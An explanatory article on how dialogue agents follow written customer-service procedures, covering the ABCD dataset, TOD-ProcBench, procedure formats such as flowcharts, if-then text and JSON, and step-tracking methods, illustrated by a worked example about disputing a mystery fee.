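# How dialogue agents follow a step-by-step service procedure when writing their next reply

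## What the agent is given and what it must say next

Task-oriented dialogue is conversation meant to complete a specific task, such as returning a jacket, disputing a charge or booking a flight. In customer service, the customer talks to an agent who can carry out the task. That agent used to be a human and is now often a program built on a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The company has a written procedure for handling the request, and the agent's replies must follow it as well as make sense to the customer.

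Older dialogue systems had an easier task. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the design that dominated the industry for more than thirty years. The program has a form, called a frame, with blanks for details like the departure city and the date. In the simplest version, it asks questions, in an order that hardly matters, until the form is full, then queries a database and reports back.

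The order of steps in a company procedure matters because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Min, Sodhi and Ramakrishnan (2023), in *Workflow-Guided Response Generation for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, give the example of a customer whose promotional code has expired. The customer's intent, the field's term for what the customer wants, is to get a working code. A dialogue system that relies only on intent would offer a new one immediately. But the company's guideline requires the agent to pull up the account and then query the system to see whether the customer qualifies, and the agent should offer a code only if they do. The intent is the same before and after this check, so even identifying it perfectly doesn't determine what the agent should say next.

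### Terms, and two meanings of "policy"

A procedure is the set of written steps and conditions for one kind of request. Papers also call it a workflow, a guideline or a standard operating procedure (SOP). A step is one thing for the agent to ask, tell, check or do. The term "action" is narrower and covers only operations that the agent carries out in a company system, such as looking up an account or changing an order, not what it says to the customer.

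A branch is a part of the procedure that applies only when a stated condition holds. *TOD-ProcBench* (Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models follow such procedures, illustrates branches with a return policy. The agent first finds out the customer's membership level. If the level is silver, the agent tells the customer that only purchases from the last six months qualify, and it gives customers at other levels a different rule.

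A single step can take several turns of the conversation. To verify an identity, for example, the agent may need a name, an email address and an order number, and may ask for them one at a time. The correct next reply therefore often continues the current step. For this reason, Min and colleagues treat everything the two sides say between one action and the next as a single block.

Compliance is agreement between what the agent says or does and what the procedure requires at that point in the conversation. A reply can be true, polite and helpful but still fail to comply because it comes too early. Researchers test for compliance in slightly different ways. Min and colleagues give the measuring program one prescribed action to compare with the reply. Ghazarian and colleagues instruct a model that judges replies to work out where in the procedure the conversation stands, and to reject any reply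 whose next action is not exactly the next step. This test is harder to apply because the judging model, like the agent, can misidentify the current step.

The word "policy" can confuse newcomers because it has more than one meaning. In business, a policy is a company rule, such as a thirty-day limit on returns. In dialogue research, Jurafsky and Martin define a dialogue policy as the part of a system that selects its next dialogue act, such as informing, requesting or confirming. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewards, uses the term more generally for any function from a situation to an action. Min and colleagues use both the business and the technical meanings in one paper. They want replies to obey company policy, and they train a policy $\pi: s_t \to a_t$, where the situation $s_t$ consists of the conversation, the procedure and the words written so far, and the action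 $a_t$ is only the next token (a word or a fragment of one).

If the language model reads the procedure as part of its input, the company can change its rules by editing a document, without changing the model. It can then expect the agent to behave differently the same day. Whether the agent does depends on how well the model follows the procedure it reads.

### The Action-Based Conversations Dataset

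Much of the research relies on the *Action-Based Conversations Dataset*, or ABCD (Chen, Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2021). It contains a little over 10,000 conversations between two people, one playing a customer of an online shop and the other playing its agent. The customers have 55 different intents, and the agents can take 30 actions. Unlike in earlier datasets, company policy constrains what the agents do. They work from a written document, the Agent Guidelines, and each intent requires its own sequence of actions.

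Chen (2021) explains in the notes to the data that each conversation starts from a scenario with a fictional customer's name, membership level, order and product. The person playing the customer gets a prompt, built from the scenario, that describes the problem without naming the intent outright. The agent has to infer the intent from the chat, find the matching guideline and work through it.

Each turn in the transcript is something the customer says, something the agent says, or a record of an action, meaning a button the agent clicked. Every turn has five labels: the intent, the type of move that comes next (take an action, say something, or end the conversation), the button, the values that go with it, and the right sentence from a list of 100 candidates. In the original ABCD task, a system therefore picks a reply rather than writing one. In 2023, Min and colleagues used the same conversations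 to study systems that write their replies freely.

Researchers still use ABCD. *TRACER* (2026), a study of how to spot failing conversations early, includes it alongside two form-filling datasets, and notes that progress in ABCD has to be tracked through the agent's actions because there are no blanks to fill in. It counts a conversation as a success if the agent completes at least 80% of the required actions in order. That rule is workable for sorting conversations but loose for judging compliance, because an agent could skip one of five required actions, possibly the eligibility check, and still be counted as successful.

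ABCD has two limits. The customers are playing a part, so they have no money at stake. All the conversations concern one fictional retailer, whose rules are short compared with those of a bank or an airline.

### The mystery fee

Ghazarian and colleagues built their tests by turning ABCD's conversations into if-then procedures, and the first example in their paper is a good one to keep in view. It concerns a customer who finds an unexplained fee on an order. Slightly reworded, the procedure runs:

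- Get the customer's full name, account ID and order ID, and use them to verify identity.
- Check the system for the reason behind the fee.
- If the company made an error, ask for the membership level.
  - Gold or Silver: ask how large the fee is, then take it off the order.
  - Bronze or Guest: explain that the fee has to stay. A Bronze member may get the offer of a manager.
- If the company made no error (prices surged, say, or the customer slipped up), explain the reason. Leave the fee in place, except as a courtesy to Gold and Silver members.

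In the conversation, Albert Sanders writes in about an extra fee on his latest invoice. The agent asks for his name and pulls up his account, then asks for the account ID and order ID, which he supplies. Two action lines then record that an identity check is in progress and that the agent is querying the system for an answer. The agent asks for his membership level, and he replies that he has a guest membership. It is now the agent's turn to reply.

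ABCD represents the procedure for this intent as a list of five actions with no conditions: pull up the account, verify identity, query the system, note the membership level, and update the order. An agent who followed the list literally would update the order even for a guest, which the full procedure does not allow. Min and colleagues note that a fully compliant conversation may contain only some of the actions on such a list, because the underlying guideline branches.

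### The task in formal terms

The agent is given the conversation so far, $H$, including the action lines; the procedure, $G$; and whatever the company's systems have returned, $D$. It must then write a single short turn, $r$. Ghazarian and colleagues ask for fewer than three sentences, and Min and colleagues allow at most two utterances.

Between input and output lie three operations. The agent has to locate the step that the conversation has reached, choose the step that comes next, and word a reply that carries it out. Ghazarian and colleagues write this split into the prompt that they give to models, and it has an older counterpart. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, set out the standard factorization for form-filling systems, in which the model first predicts the state of the form, then an action, then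 the response. With the procedure added to the input, and with $\ell$ for the step reached and $n$ for the next one, the same idea reads:

$$p(\ell, n, r \mid H, G, D) = p(\ell \mid H, G, D)\; p(n \mid \ell, H, G, D)\; p(r \mid n, \ell, H, G, D)$$

The first factor is step tracking, the second is the choice of the next step, and the third is the wording. This factorization is just the chain rule of probability, which holds for any three quantities, but it helps diagnose errors because a model can fail at each factor separately. A failure at an early factor usually spoils the later ones. For example, if the model chooses the wrong step, the reply will be wrong however well it is worded.

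This version differs from the form-filling one in two ways. For Zhang and colleagues, the state is a list of the customer's wishes (Italian food, city centre), whereas here it is a position in a document. Their formula also has no $G$, so the system learns any rules it follows from its training conversations, and adding a rule requires new training data.

A model may have to perform the three operations even when the prompt doesn't spell them out. *Beyond IVR* (2026), a test of customer-support agents, includes a prompt that divides a procedure into sections, each with its own numbered steps and tools. Step tracking is left entirely to the model, which is instructed to keep track of its current section and to move on only once the previous section's conditions are met.

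For Sanders, the first operation is straightforward. The agent has collected the details, started the identity check, sent the query and learned the membership level. The procedure then splits according to what the query returned, but both branches leave a guest's fee in place, so the second operation has the same result either way. The agent only has to tell him that the fee stays, without adding anything.

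### Three possible replies

Ghazarian and colleagues offer three candidates for the agent's turn.

| Reply | The fee | Its cause |
|---|---|---|
| "i am sorry, this fee was not a mistake and i cannot remove it" | stays | no company error |
| "that's great, i will be able to remove the fee for you" | goes | not stated |
| "i am sorry, this fee was a mistake and i will remove it" | goes | company error |

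Ghazarian and colleagues point out that the second and third replies break the procedure, although an earlier automatic scorer passed all three. This is clear even without knowing why Sanders was charged, because no branch waives the fee for a guest. Of the three operations, the mistake is in choosing the step, since both replies carry out one meant for Gold and Silver members.

The remaining reply, the first, gets the fee right, but it also tells Sanders that the fee was not a mistake. A statement is grounded if the procedure, the conversation or the result of a lookup supports it. Nothing shown supports this one, because the transcript records that the agent queried the system but not what the system returned. The example doesn't address this problem, which also affects the third reply's confident claim that the fee "was a mistake".

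The first reply may be false as well as unsupported. The procedure has the agent ask for the membership level after finding a company error, and this agent did ask. If the agent was following the steps in order, the lookup presumably returned "company error", which contradicts what the reply tells the customer. This inference is uncertain because the other branch makes an exception for Gold and Silver members, so an agent there might also want to know the level. But the reply would fall short on that branch too, because the procedure requires the agent to explain the reason for the fee and the reply gives none.

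A safer reply might be "I'm sorry, but we can't remove this fee on a guest membership." The procedure and the conversation fully support it. If the company was at fault, this reply meets all the procedure's requirements. If not, Sanders should still get a reason, which a model with only the transcript can't give, whereas a human agent would have had the answer on the screen.

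## How service procedures are written down for a model

The mystery-fee procedure is written as nested if-then sentences. Researchers have also given models procedures as lists, charts, sample dialogue and code. These formats differ most in how they handle a rule that depends on who the customer is. The returns rule from the same fictional shop is a useful test because it lets a gold member return an item at any time but normally gives a guest 30 days.

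### Lists of slots and lists of actions

The simplest format is a list of what the agent needs to know. Rastogi, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents*, built the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) around it. Each service, such as a flight-booking system, comes with a schema that describes its intents and its slots (the blanks of a form-filling system) in plain language. For booking a one-way flight, the schema contains:

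- Required slots: where from, where to, which airline, what date.
- Optional slots: seating class, number of passengers, whether the ticket is refundable.

The system can't make a booking until every slot that the schema requires has a value. Because the model reads the schema as input, developers can add a service without collecting new training conversations. Ghazarian and colleagues say the schema also sets the order in which the agent fills the slots, but Rastogi and colleagues define only a set of required slots.

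A schema for returns could make membership level a required slot. The agent would then have to ask for it, but the schema would not specify what to do with the answer. The shop's own software would have to apply the 30-day rule and accept or refuse the return. This approach works well enough for bookings and is still in use. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) links SGD's schemas to a current standard for describing outside tools to language models.

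The *Action-Based Conversations Dataset* (ABCD) adds order. Its entry for returning an item in the wrong size is a flat sequence:

`pull-up-account → validate-purchase → membership → enter-details → update-order`

Membership is now a step with a fixed place, but, as in ABCD's list for the mystery fee, no later step depends on it.

### Flowcharts and sample turns

Mosig, Mehri and Kober (2020), in *STAR*, use "schema" to mean a flowchart of the ideal conversation. They collected 5,820 conversations covering 24 tasks. One person played the customer, and another played the assistant, following the chart and choosing ready-made replies where possible. The chart for booking a doctor's appointment, slightly simplified, is stored like this:

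- ask name → ask which doctor → ask day → ask time → ask symptoms → check availability
- *available* → offer the appointment
- *unavailable* → say so
- *yes* → book → confirm
- *no* → ask which doctor

Each node (a box on the chart) has at most one arrow out, so the current node determines the next step. The branches are in the italic nodes, which stand for incoming events, such as a lookup result or the customer's answer. The chart can also loop. For example, a customer who turns down the appointment goes back to choosing a doctor.

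This design suits branches that depend on the latest event. Branching on membership level is harder, because the customer may state it several steps before it matters. With one arrow per node, the chart would need a separate copy of the intervening steps for each level.

The model that Mosig and colleagues trained on these charts used BERT, a text encoder from 2018, to turn the conversation into a vector $h$ and the nodes' texts into a matrix $K$. With $V$ recording which action follows each node, the chart's prediction for the next action is

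$$P_{\text{chart}} = \mathrm{softmax}(h^{\top}K)\,V$$

The model finds the nodes that best match the conversation and follows one arrow from them to predict what comes next. It then blends this prediction with an ordinary classifier's, because customers don't always keep to the chart. The chart helped little, because the model could barely apply it. On tasks the model had trained on, it gave no benefit: for conversations that stayed on the chart, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) was 73.3 without it and 71.1 with it. On tasks left out of training, the chart raised the score only from 36.5 to 36.8, and on whole new domains from 34.8 to 37.2.

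Larger language models made it possible to put the procedure directly into the prompt. *SGP-TOD* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) did this with GPT-3.5 and other models of that period, using a method called schema-guided prompting. One prompt lists the slots with sample values, and the model uses it to turn what the customer wants into a database query. A second prompt contains a "policy skeleton" of roughly 10 to 20 template turns. Each pairs something the customer might say, or a database result, with an action and a reply. If the database returns one restaurant, for example, the action is to recommend it and the reply is "How does [restaurant_name] sound?"

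Removing the skeleton cut GPT-3.5's success rate from 72.5% to 56.2% on MultiWOZ 2.2, a collection of tourist-information conversations. The skeleton was also easy to extend. When Zhang, Peng and colleagues added four slots, including dishes and prices, to a restaurant task, four new template turns raised the success rate from 30% to 86%. But because the skeleton conveys the procedure through examples, every condition needs its own sample turn. The returns rule has four membership levels, three of them with a deadline, so that one decision would take at least seven turns.

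### If-then text, nested and flattened

TOD-ProcBench, the test by Ghazarian and colleagues, states the conditions directly. In its nested format, a shortened and reworded version of the wrong-size procedure reads:

- If the customer wants to return an item because of its size:
  - Validate the purchase and ask for the membership level.
  - If guest:
    - If the purchase is under 30 days old, or the customer has the receipt or original packaging: allow the return.
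    - Otherwise: refuse it.
  - If gold: allow it.
  - If the return is allowed: get an address and provide a shipping label.

Indentation carries much of the meaning here. The line that refuses the return applies only to guests, and only because of where it stands. The flattened format removes this dependence by repeating every condition that applies:

- If wrong-size return AND guest AND (under 30 days OR has receipt or packaging): allow the return.
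- If wrong-size return AND gold: allow the return.

Formally, each entry pairs a conjunction of conditions with a sequence of actions, $(c_1 \wedge \dots \wedge c_k,\ \langle a_1, \dots, a_m \rangle)$. The third format puts the same pairs into JSON, a notation that programs can read:

```
{"conditions": ["wrong-size return", "gold"],
 "actions": ["allow the return"]}
```

All three versions contain the same rules and can express a branch on a customer attribute. Flattening makes each entry readable on its own but lengthens the document. In one published example, about an email that shows the wrong quantity, the opening condition appears once in the nested version and seven times in the flattened one. The JSON version is less exact than it looks because its conditions are still English phrases that a model has to interpret.

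None of the formats helps with the last line of the nested procedure, which depends on whether "the return is allowed." The agent decides this in an earlier branch, rather than getting it from the customer or a database, and has to carry the result forward.

### Where TOD-ProcBench's documents came from

Ghazarian and colleagues used a language model to infer the policies that agents followed in ABCD's conversations, rather than copying the shop's guidelines. They grouped the conversations by intent, about 146 for each, gave the model one worked example in the prompt, and asked for specifics, such as the return deadline for each membership level. This produced 55 documents, one per intent, with conditions up to four levels deep and an average of 2.2 branches at each split.

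Human annotators then compared the documents with 1,004 test conversations, with three annotators for each pair. They judged whether the document accurately reflected the conversation and whether it left out anything important. All three agreed on 63% of the conversations. By majority vote, the document was accurate in 82% of cases and left out something important in 15%. Documents for recovering a password or username did best, while those for broad topics such as shirts, timing and general policy did worst. Ghazarian and colleagues kept 769 pairs as high quality, although they say the material for their first task came from all 1,004 conversations.

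Deriving rules from agents' behaviour could turn a habitual mistake into policy, and would leave out any rule that never came up. The annotators couldn't catch either problem because they compared each document with a conversation, not with the original guidelines. In the published samples, a silver member who asks about the return policy hears that the limit is six months, but the wrong-size procedure also accepts older purchases if the customer has the receipt or packaging. An agent who correctly follows the return-policy document could therefore mislead the customer about wrong-size returns.

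### What changing the format did

Ghazarian and colleagues ran six models on all three formats. In one task, each model received all 55 documents and part of a conversation, and had to pick the right document and name the next action. In another, it received the right document and wrote the reply, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged for compliance. The table gives the percentage of correct or compliant answers for English conversations.

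| Model | Pick document and action: nested | Flattened | JSON | Write reply: nested | Flattened | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39.3 | 39.5 | 38.7 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 33.1 | 20.8 | 25.4 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 94.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 | 29.6 | 20.5 | 31.9 | 92.5 | 93.6 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.2 | 28.5 | 21.1 | 22.7 | 22.1 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.2 | 18.5 | 17.4 | 89.5 | 87.3 | 87.0 |
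| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.6 | 14.5 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 16.1 | 15.1 |

No format was best for every model. On the first task, nested text was best for three models, flattened text for two and JSON for one. Some of the gaps were large. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 scored 12 points lower when the documents were flattened.

Much of that loss came from picking the wrong document. This model found the right one 73% of the time with nested text and 47% with flattened text. When it could name two candidates, the figures were 87% and 86%, so the difference nearly disappeared. In the reply task, where the model already had the right document, no model's scores varied by as much as three points between formats. (The very low reply scores in the table are a separate matter, which Ghazarian and colleagues attribute to models ignoring the required output layout.)

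For a company, then, the choice among these three formats probably matters less than giving the agent the right procedure. The six models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the format that worked best for each is a poor guide to what works best for current models.

### A procedure language with preconditions

*FLOWAGENT* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Procedure Description Language for writing part of a procedure in a form that a program can check. A document in the language begins with a name and description, then defines API nodes for calling outside systems and ANSWER nodes for replying to the user. The procedure itself comes last, written in a mixture of pseudocode and ordinary language.

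Their example books hospital appointments. Its API nodes include these preconditions, lightly reformatted:

```
check_hospital      needs: nothing
check_department    needs: check_hospital
query_appointment   needs: check_hospital, check_department
register_hospital   needs: query_appointment
```

The pseudocode then handles the branches, with the agent registering the patient if there are free slots and looking for other hospitals if there are none. The preconditions allow more than one path, unlike a flowchart. A patient who changes hospitals halfway through can go back, but the agent still can't register anyone before querying the appointments. Separate programs enforce this order, and Shi and colleagues report better task completion with them than without.

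A precondition records only that a step has happened, though, not its result. `register_hospital` becomes available once the agent has queried the appointments, even if the query found none. The mystery fee would have the same problem. The pseudocode could state that guests must pay, but a precondition on removing the fee could only require the agent to have asked for the membership level, and Albert Sanders, the guest in that example, would meet that requirement.

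### Typed steps in a commercial product

A commercial version of the idea appears in ElevenLabs' *Structured procedures*, the documentation for a platform on which companies build conversational agents. The author of a procedure chooses a type for each step, and the type determines what the agent can do there. The main ones are:

- **Ask** requests information and waits for an answer.
- **Tell** conveys something in the agent's own words.
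- **Say** speaks an exact message.
- **Tool** calls an outside system.
- **If** chooses between branches.
- **Sub-procedure** runs another procedure and then returns.

If steps can't contain other If steps, so the mystery fee needs two procedures. A simplified version might be:

1. Ask for the order ID.
2. Tool: look up the reason for the fee.
3. If the company made an error, run the sub-procedure "wrongful fee". Else, Tell the customer the reason.

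The sub-procedure would be:

1. Ask for the membership level.
2. If Gold or Silver, use a Tool to remove the fee. Else, Say "I'm sorry, but we can't remove this fee on your membership."

The first If step can use an expression, which compares a stored value, here the lookup result, with a fixed one. The second If step has to use a text condition, which the model judges, because expressions can't read what the customer has just said. To test membership exactly, a company would have to look up the customer's level in the account, which would also stop customers from simply claiming to be Gold.

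Two other rules could surprise an author. If no condition matches and there is no Else, the procedure continues to the next step. Later steps can't use what happened inside a branch, so the line "if the return is allowed" would fail unless the author had saved that decision in a variable.

Say and Tell both deliver one message and move on, but Tell gives the model more freedom. With Tell, the author supplies an instruction, such as to explain that refunds take five to ten business days, and the model writes the sentence. The model can match the customer's tone and refer to what they said earlier, but it can also turn the estimate into a promise that the money will arrive by Friday. With Say, the model has no choice of wording. In terms of the three operations, the third factor, $p(r \mid n, \ell, H, G, D)$, is 1 for a single sentence and 0 for all others. That suits legal notices and refusals,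 but every customer gets the same wording, and the author has to supply a translation for each additional language.

A message sent word for word can still be false. On this platform, if a Tool step fails and the author has provided recovery steps, the agent runs them and then continues to the step after the Tool step. If the recovery step only apologises and the next step is a Say with the message "Your refund has been submitted.", the agent will apologise for the failed refund and then tell the customer it was submitted.

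## Working out which step the conversation has reached

A language model that receives a procedure as text has to infer the current step from the conversation, whereas software that runs the procedure one step at a time keeps a record of that step. This inference, called step tracking, is the factor $p(\ell \mid H, G, D)$ in the earlier formula. An early approach compared the agent's words with the text of each step. Now a language model usually reads the whole conversation and identifies the current step.

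### Matching the agent's words to a step

The simplest explicit method is a short algorithm that tracks which step of a recipe a conversation has reached. Le, Guo and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Improved Instruction Ordering in Recipe-Grounded Conversation*, a study of agents that talk a user through a recipe. They first trained GPT-J, an open language model from 2021, on such conversations. When annotators checked 131 of its replies, 49.6% were correct and 22.9% gave part of the recipe in the wrong order, the most common error. Le and colleagues suspected that the model was failing to track the current step, so they wrote the algorithm to do this.

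The algorithm defines the position as the last step that the agent gave. Each time the agent speaks, it compares the agent's turn $U$ with every sentence $r$ of every step $R_i$. A step's score is that of its best sentence, and $b$ is the step with the highest score:

$$s_i = \max_{r \in R_i} f(U, r), \qquad b = \arg\max_i s_i$$

The new position $T_t$ depends on that score and on the old position $T_{t-1}$:

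$$T_t = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } s_b > \alpha_2, \text{ or if } b = T_{t-1}+1 \text{ and } s_b > \alpha_1 \\ T_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\alpha_1$ is lower than $\alpha_2$, which makes it easier to move to the next step than to jump elsewhere. If no step matches well enough, the position doesn't change.

Le and colleagues tried two measures for the similarity $f$. The first, word overlap, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. The second compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. They used thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 for word overlap, and 0.5 and 0.6 for embeddings.

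The word-overlap version is easy to try by hand on Albert Sanders's conversation about the mystery fee. In the original wording, the first three steps are (1) "Get customer's full name, account ID, and order ID to verify identity", (2) "Check system for reason behind the extra fee" and (3) "Ask customer's membership level". The position starts at 0.

| Agent's turn | Best match | Score | New position |
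|---|---|---|---|
| "okay, can I have your name?" | Step 1 | 2 × 1 / 18 = 0.11 | 0 |
| "can i have your account id and order id?" | Step 1 | 2 × 5 / 21 = 0.48 | 1 |
| "what is your membership level?" | Step 3 | 2 × 2 / 9 = 0.44 | 3 |

The first turn belongs to step 1, but the algorithm misses the match because the two share only the word "name". The third turn correctly moves the position past step 2, which the agent carried out by querying the system. But the algorithm has no evidence of the query, so it would have moved past step 2 even if the agent had forgotten to run it.

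Negation is a worse problem. If the agent says "we can't remove this fee", the two words it shares with the step "Remove fee from order" give a score of 0.44, and the algorithm would record that the agent had reached that step.

Le and colleagues labelled 1,145 test turns by hand. Word overlap found the right step in 79.0% of them and embeddings in 79.4%. They think word overlap did so well because ingredients and utensils are hard to paraphrase. The recipes were also short, with about four steps each, and the agent usually stayed on the same step or moved to the next one. A service procedure with many similar steps would probably be harder.

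Le and colleagues then used the tracked position to shorten the recipe they gave GPT-J. Correct replies rose from 49.6% to 55.7% when GPT-J received only the steps from the current one onward, and to 56.4% when it received only the current step and its neighbours. These are gains of eight and nine replies out of 131, mostly from fewer irrelevant replies. The tracker was meant to reduce wrong-order replies, but their share hardly changed, from 22.9% with the full recipe to 20.6% and 23.7% with the two shortened versions. Annotators did rate fewer of these wrong-order replies as completely wrong.

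The early 2023 version of ChatGPT did much better without any tracker. Given the whole recipe and the conversation so far, it got 89.3% of its replies right in a sample of the same size, and 6.1% were in the wrong order.

### Letting a language model read the conversation

TOD-ProcBench tests something close to step tracking in a task that asks a language model to pick the right document and name the next action. Ghazarian and colleagues cut off each of 1,004 ABCD conversations after every customer turn, which gave 6,953 partial conversations. The model received the 55 documents and a list of possible actions, each with the condition for using it, including an "empty" action for when the agent has nothing left to do. It saw three worked examples and had to write out its reasoning before answering.

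The table shows the percentage of answers each model got right with the document format that suited it best. The last three columns show the score for getting both parts right on turns in the first, middle and final thirds of the conversation.

| Model | Right document | Right document and action | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 38.3 | 41.6 |
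| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 73.1 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 33.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 | 70.6 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 33.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.9 | 31.2 | 16.5 | 28.3 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.0 | 14.5 | 14.6 | 14.8 | 13.9 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model overall, usually found the right document, but when it did, it chose the right action 48% of the time (39.5 / 82.7). Recognising the customer's situation is evidently easier than acting on it. *SAGE* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found the same for 27 models.

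The Claude models scored about the same throughout the conversation, while Qwen and Gemma improved a lot towards the end. Ghazarian and colleagues attribute this improvement to the smaller models having more of the conversation to read. That's plausible, but it doesn't explain why Qwen3-14B beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 11 points in the final third. It would be surprising if a model that is much weaker overall were better at following a long conversation, so the score may also measure something else.

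### What the 39% measures

The test has one correct action for each partial conversation, taken from what a human agent did. Ghazarian and colleagues started with ABCD's list of actions for the conversation, identified the ones that matched what the agent had said so far, and used the first action left as the correct answer. This method is a form of step tracking, so it can go wrong in the same ways. The test also gives no credit for taking actions in a different order, even when the procedure allows it.

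The rule looks especially doubtful at the start of a conversation. Sanders's first message asks about an extra fee. No action has happened yet, so the correct answer under the rule is the first action on the list, pulling up his account. But under the prompt, that action applies when the customer has given personal information such as a name, and Sanders hasn't. A model that applied this condition as written would be marked wrong.

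The published examples of the test's input also leave out the lines that record completed actions. In one conversation, Joseph Banter's order seems to be lost. In the full transcript, he gives his address, the agent updates the order with it, and he then says the missing item is a pair of Michael Kors jeans. The correct next action is to make a new purchase. The test input omits the line about the update, so the agent appears not to have used the address yet. "Update the order" is then a reasonable answer, but the test counts it as an error.

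Some of the conditions also overlap. When Sanders gives his account ID and order ID, his message fits the conditions for entering details, validating a purchase and verifying his identity. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that such overlaps made the actions hard to predict.

The prompt also tells the model to choose the action by reading "only the last agent and customer turns". The current step often depends on what happened much earlier, so a model that follows this instruction can't track steps properly. The 39% is therefore a weaker measure of tracking over a whole conversation than it seems.

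All this suggests that the models are better than their scores indicate, though it's hard to say by how much. One way to find out would be to give trained human agents the same inputs. If they also scored well below 100%, their shortfall would show how much of the error comes from the test. The test still picks up real differences between models, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right document more often than its predecessors.

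### Results with newer models

Newer models seem to have no published results on this task. The closest substitute is *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026), which tests maintenance assistants. A model receives one troubleshooting flowchart of 7 to 60 boxes and a conversation with someone inspecting a faulty machine. It has to work out the current box from the conversation and name the next step.

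Ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Nemotron 3 Super, named the right step 70% to 85% of the time. They differed more in how often they recognised the end of the procedure. Qwen3 235B stopped when it should have in 98.5% of cases, but GPT-4o Mini did so in only 38.8%.

Llama 3.3 70B came first in this test, with 85.0%, but last in TOD-ProcBench, with 14.5%. The model is the same, so the gap must come from the tests. Gil de Avalle and colleagues gave each model the right flowchart, while Ghazarian and colleagues made it choose from 55 documents. In the ordinary maintenance conversations, each remark by the operator matches a single arrow out of the current box, and no hidden system lookups affect the route. A language model also wrote the operators' remarks from a chosen path through the chart, which probably makes the path easier to recover than it would be from real people's remarks.

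Neither result is a good estimate of how well a current customer-service agent would perform. The maintenance test is cleaner than real service work, and TOD-ProcBench has doubtful labels. The ten models are also mostly small or mid-sized rather than the strongest of 2026.

*DialFork* (2026) asked models to read a finished conversation and find the turn where the agent first left the procedure. Without access to the procedure, open-weight models were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.5 turns. With it, Llama 3.3 70B did best but was still off by 1.8. The procedure clearly helped, but the model often picked the wrong turn even with the whole conversation available.

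### Four hard cases

The mystery-fee procedure shows why a single step number is often not enough. In another ABCD conversation, the customer opens with "hi, this is albert sanders, gold member". If he had begun that way when asking about the fee, he would have answered the question in step 3 before the agent had finished step 1. The recipe algorithm would miss this because it reads only the agent's turns, and the agent might then ask for the membership level he had already given.

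A tracker can avoid this by recording facts as well as a position. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a program that uses simple rules to reduce each message, whether from the agent or the customer, to a few facts, such as which checks the agent has made and what the customer has reported. Such a tracker would record "membership: gold" whenever Sanders mentioned it, and the agent could skip the question.

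Whether the agent should skip this step depends on how far the company trusts what customers say. The mystery-fee procedure only tells the agent to ask for the level. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a stricter rule, in a system where a second language model tracks the agent's place in a chart of the company's policy. Facts that affect eligibility count only after a system lookup confirms them, while the customer's choices and consent count as soon as the customer states them. Under that rule, the agent would still need to check Sanders's claim to be a gold member.

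A question unrelated to the procedure is easier to handle. Suppose the agent asks for an order ID, and Sanders asks whether the shop sells jeans. The agent should answer or decline, then ask for the order ID again. In *TWIZ-v2*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2023) handled such detours in a cooking assistant by storing checkpoints in a stack, which let the program return the user to the main task. The recipe algorithm would also usually work, since a reply about jeans matches no step and leaves the position unchanged.

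Models have more trouble with questions that seem related to the procedure. Sanders might ask whether the fee has anything to do with a recent change of courier. The procedure doesn't cover that, but a model could easily jump to the step for explaining the fee. Gil de Avalle and colleagues call this error forced mapping, where the model picks an existing step that the user's remark doesn't justify. The ten models they tested did this on 16% to 67% of remarks that fell outside the flowchart. The models did much better on wholly unrelated questions, where the best correctly named no step up to 98.5% of the time.

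After getting one of these remarks wrong, the models named the right step on the next turn only 1% to 9% of the time. After handling the remark correctly, they almost always picked up the procedure again. But the scripted operators kept to their path whatever the model said, so they never objected to a wrong step. Sanders presumably would object, which might help the agent recover.

A corrected answer can undo work that the agent has already done. If Sanders says that he is a silver member after all, the agent doesn't need to repeat the identity check, but it may now have to ask how large the fee is and remove it instead of explaining that the fee stays. If he corrects his order ID, the agent may have to verify his identity and look up the fee again, because it used the old number for both. The tracker therefore has to record which results depend on which answers.

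An agent can also make the opposite mistake and repeat a finished step just because the customer mentions it. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested this in simulated purchasing projects. In one, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate. The user then mentioned that step again with a new work-order number, but didn't ask for it to be redone. Qwen3-235B, without step-by-step reasoning, repeated the step. It made the same mistake with a checklist that marked the step as done, even after stating that the step was done.

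Across all the projects, the checklist raised that model's success rate from 38% to 55%. Zhang and colleagues kept the checklist perfectly accurate, so the model had the right information about each step even when it failed. The remaining failures were therefore not tracking errors in the usual sense.

The last case is the system lookup that decides whether the company or Sanders caused the fee. If the input leaves out action lines, the model can't determine whether the lookup took place. Even with those lines, the input doesn't include the result, which the agent's question about membership only hints at.

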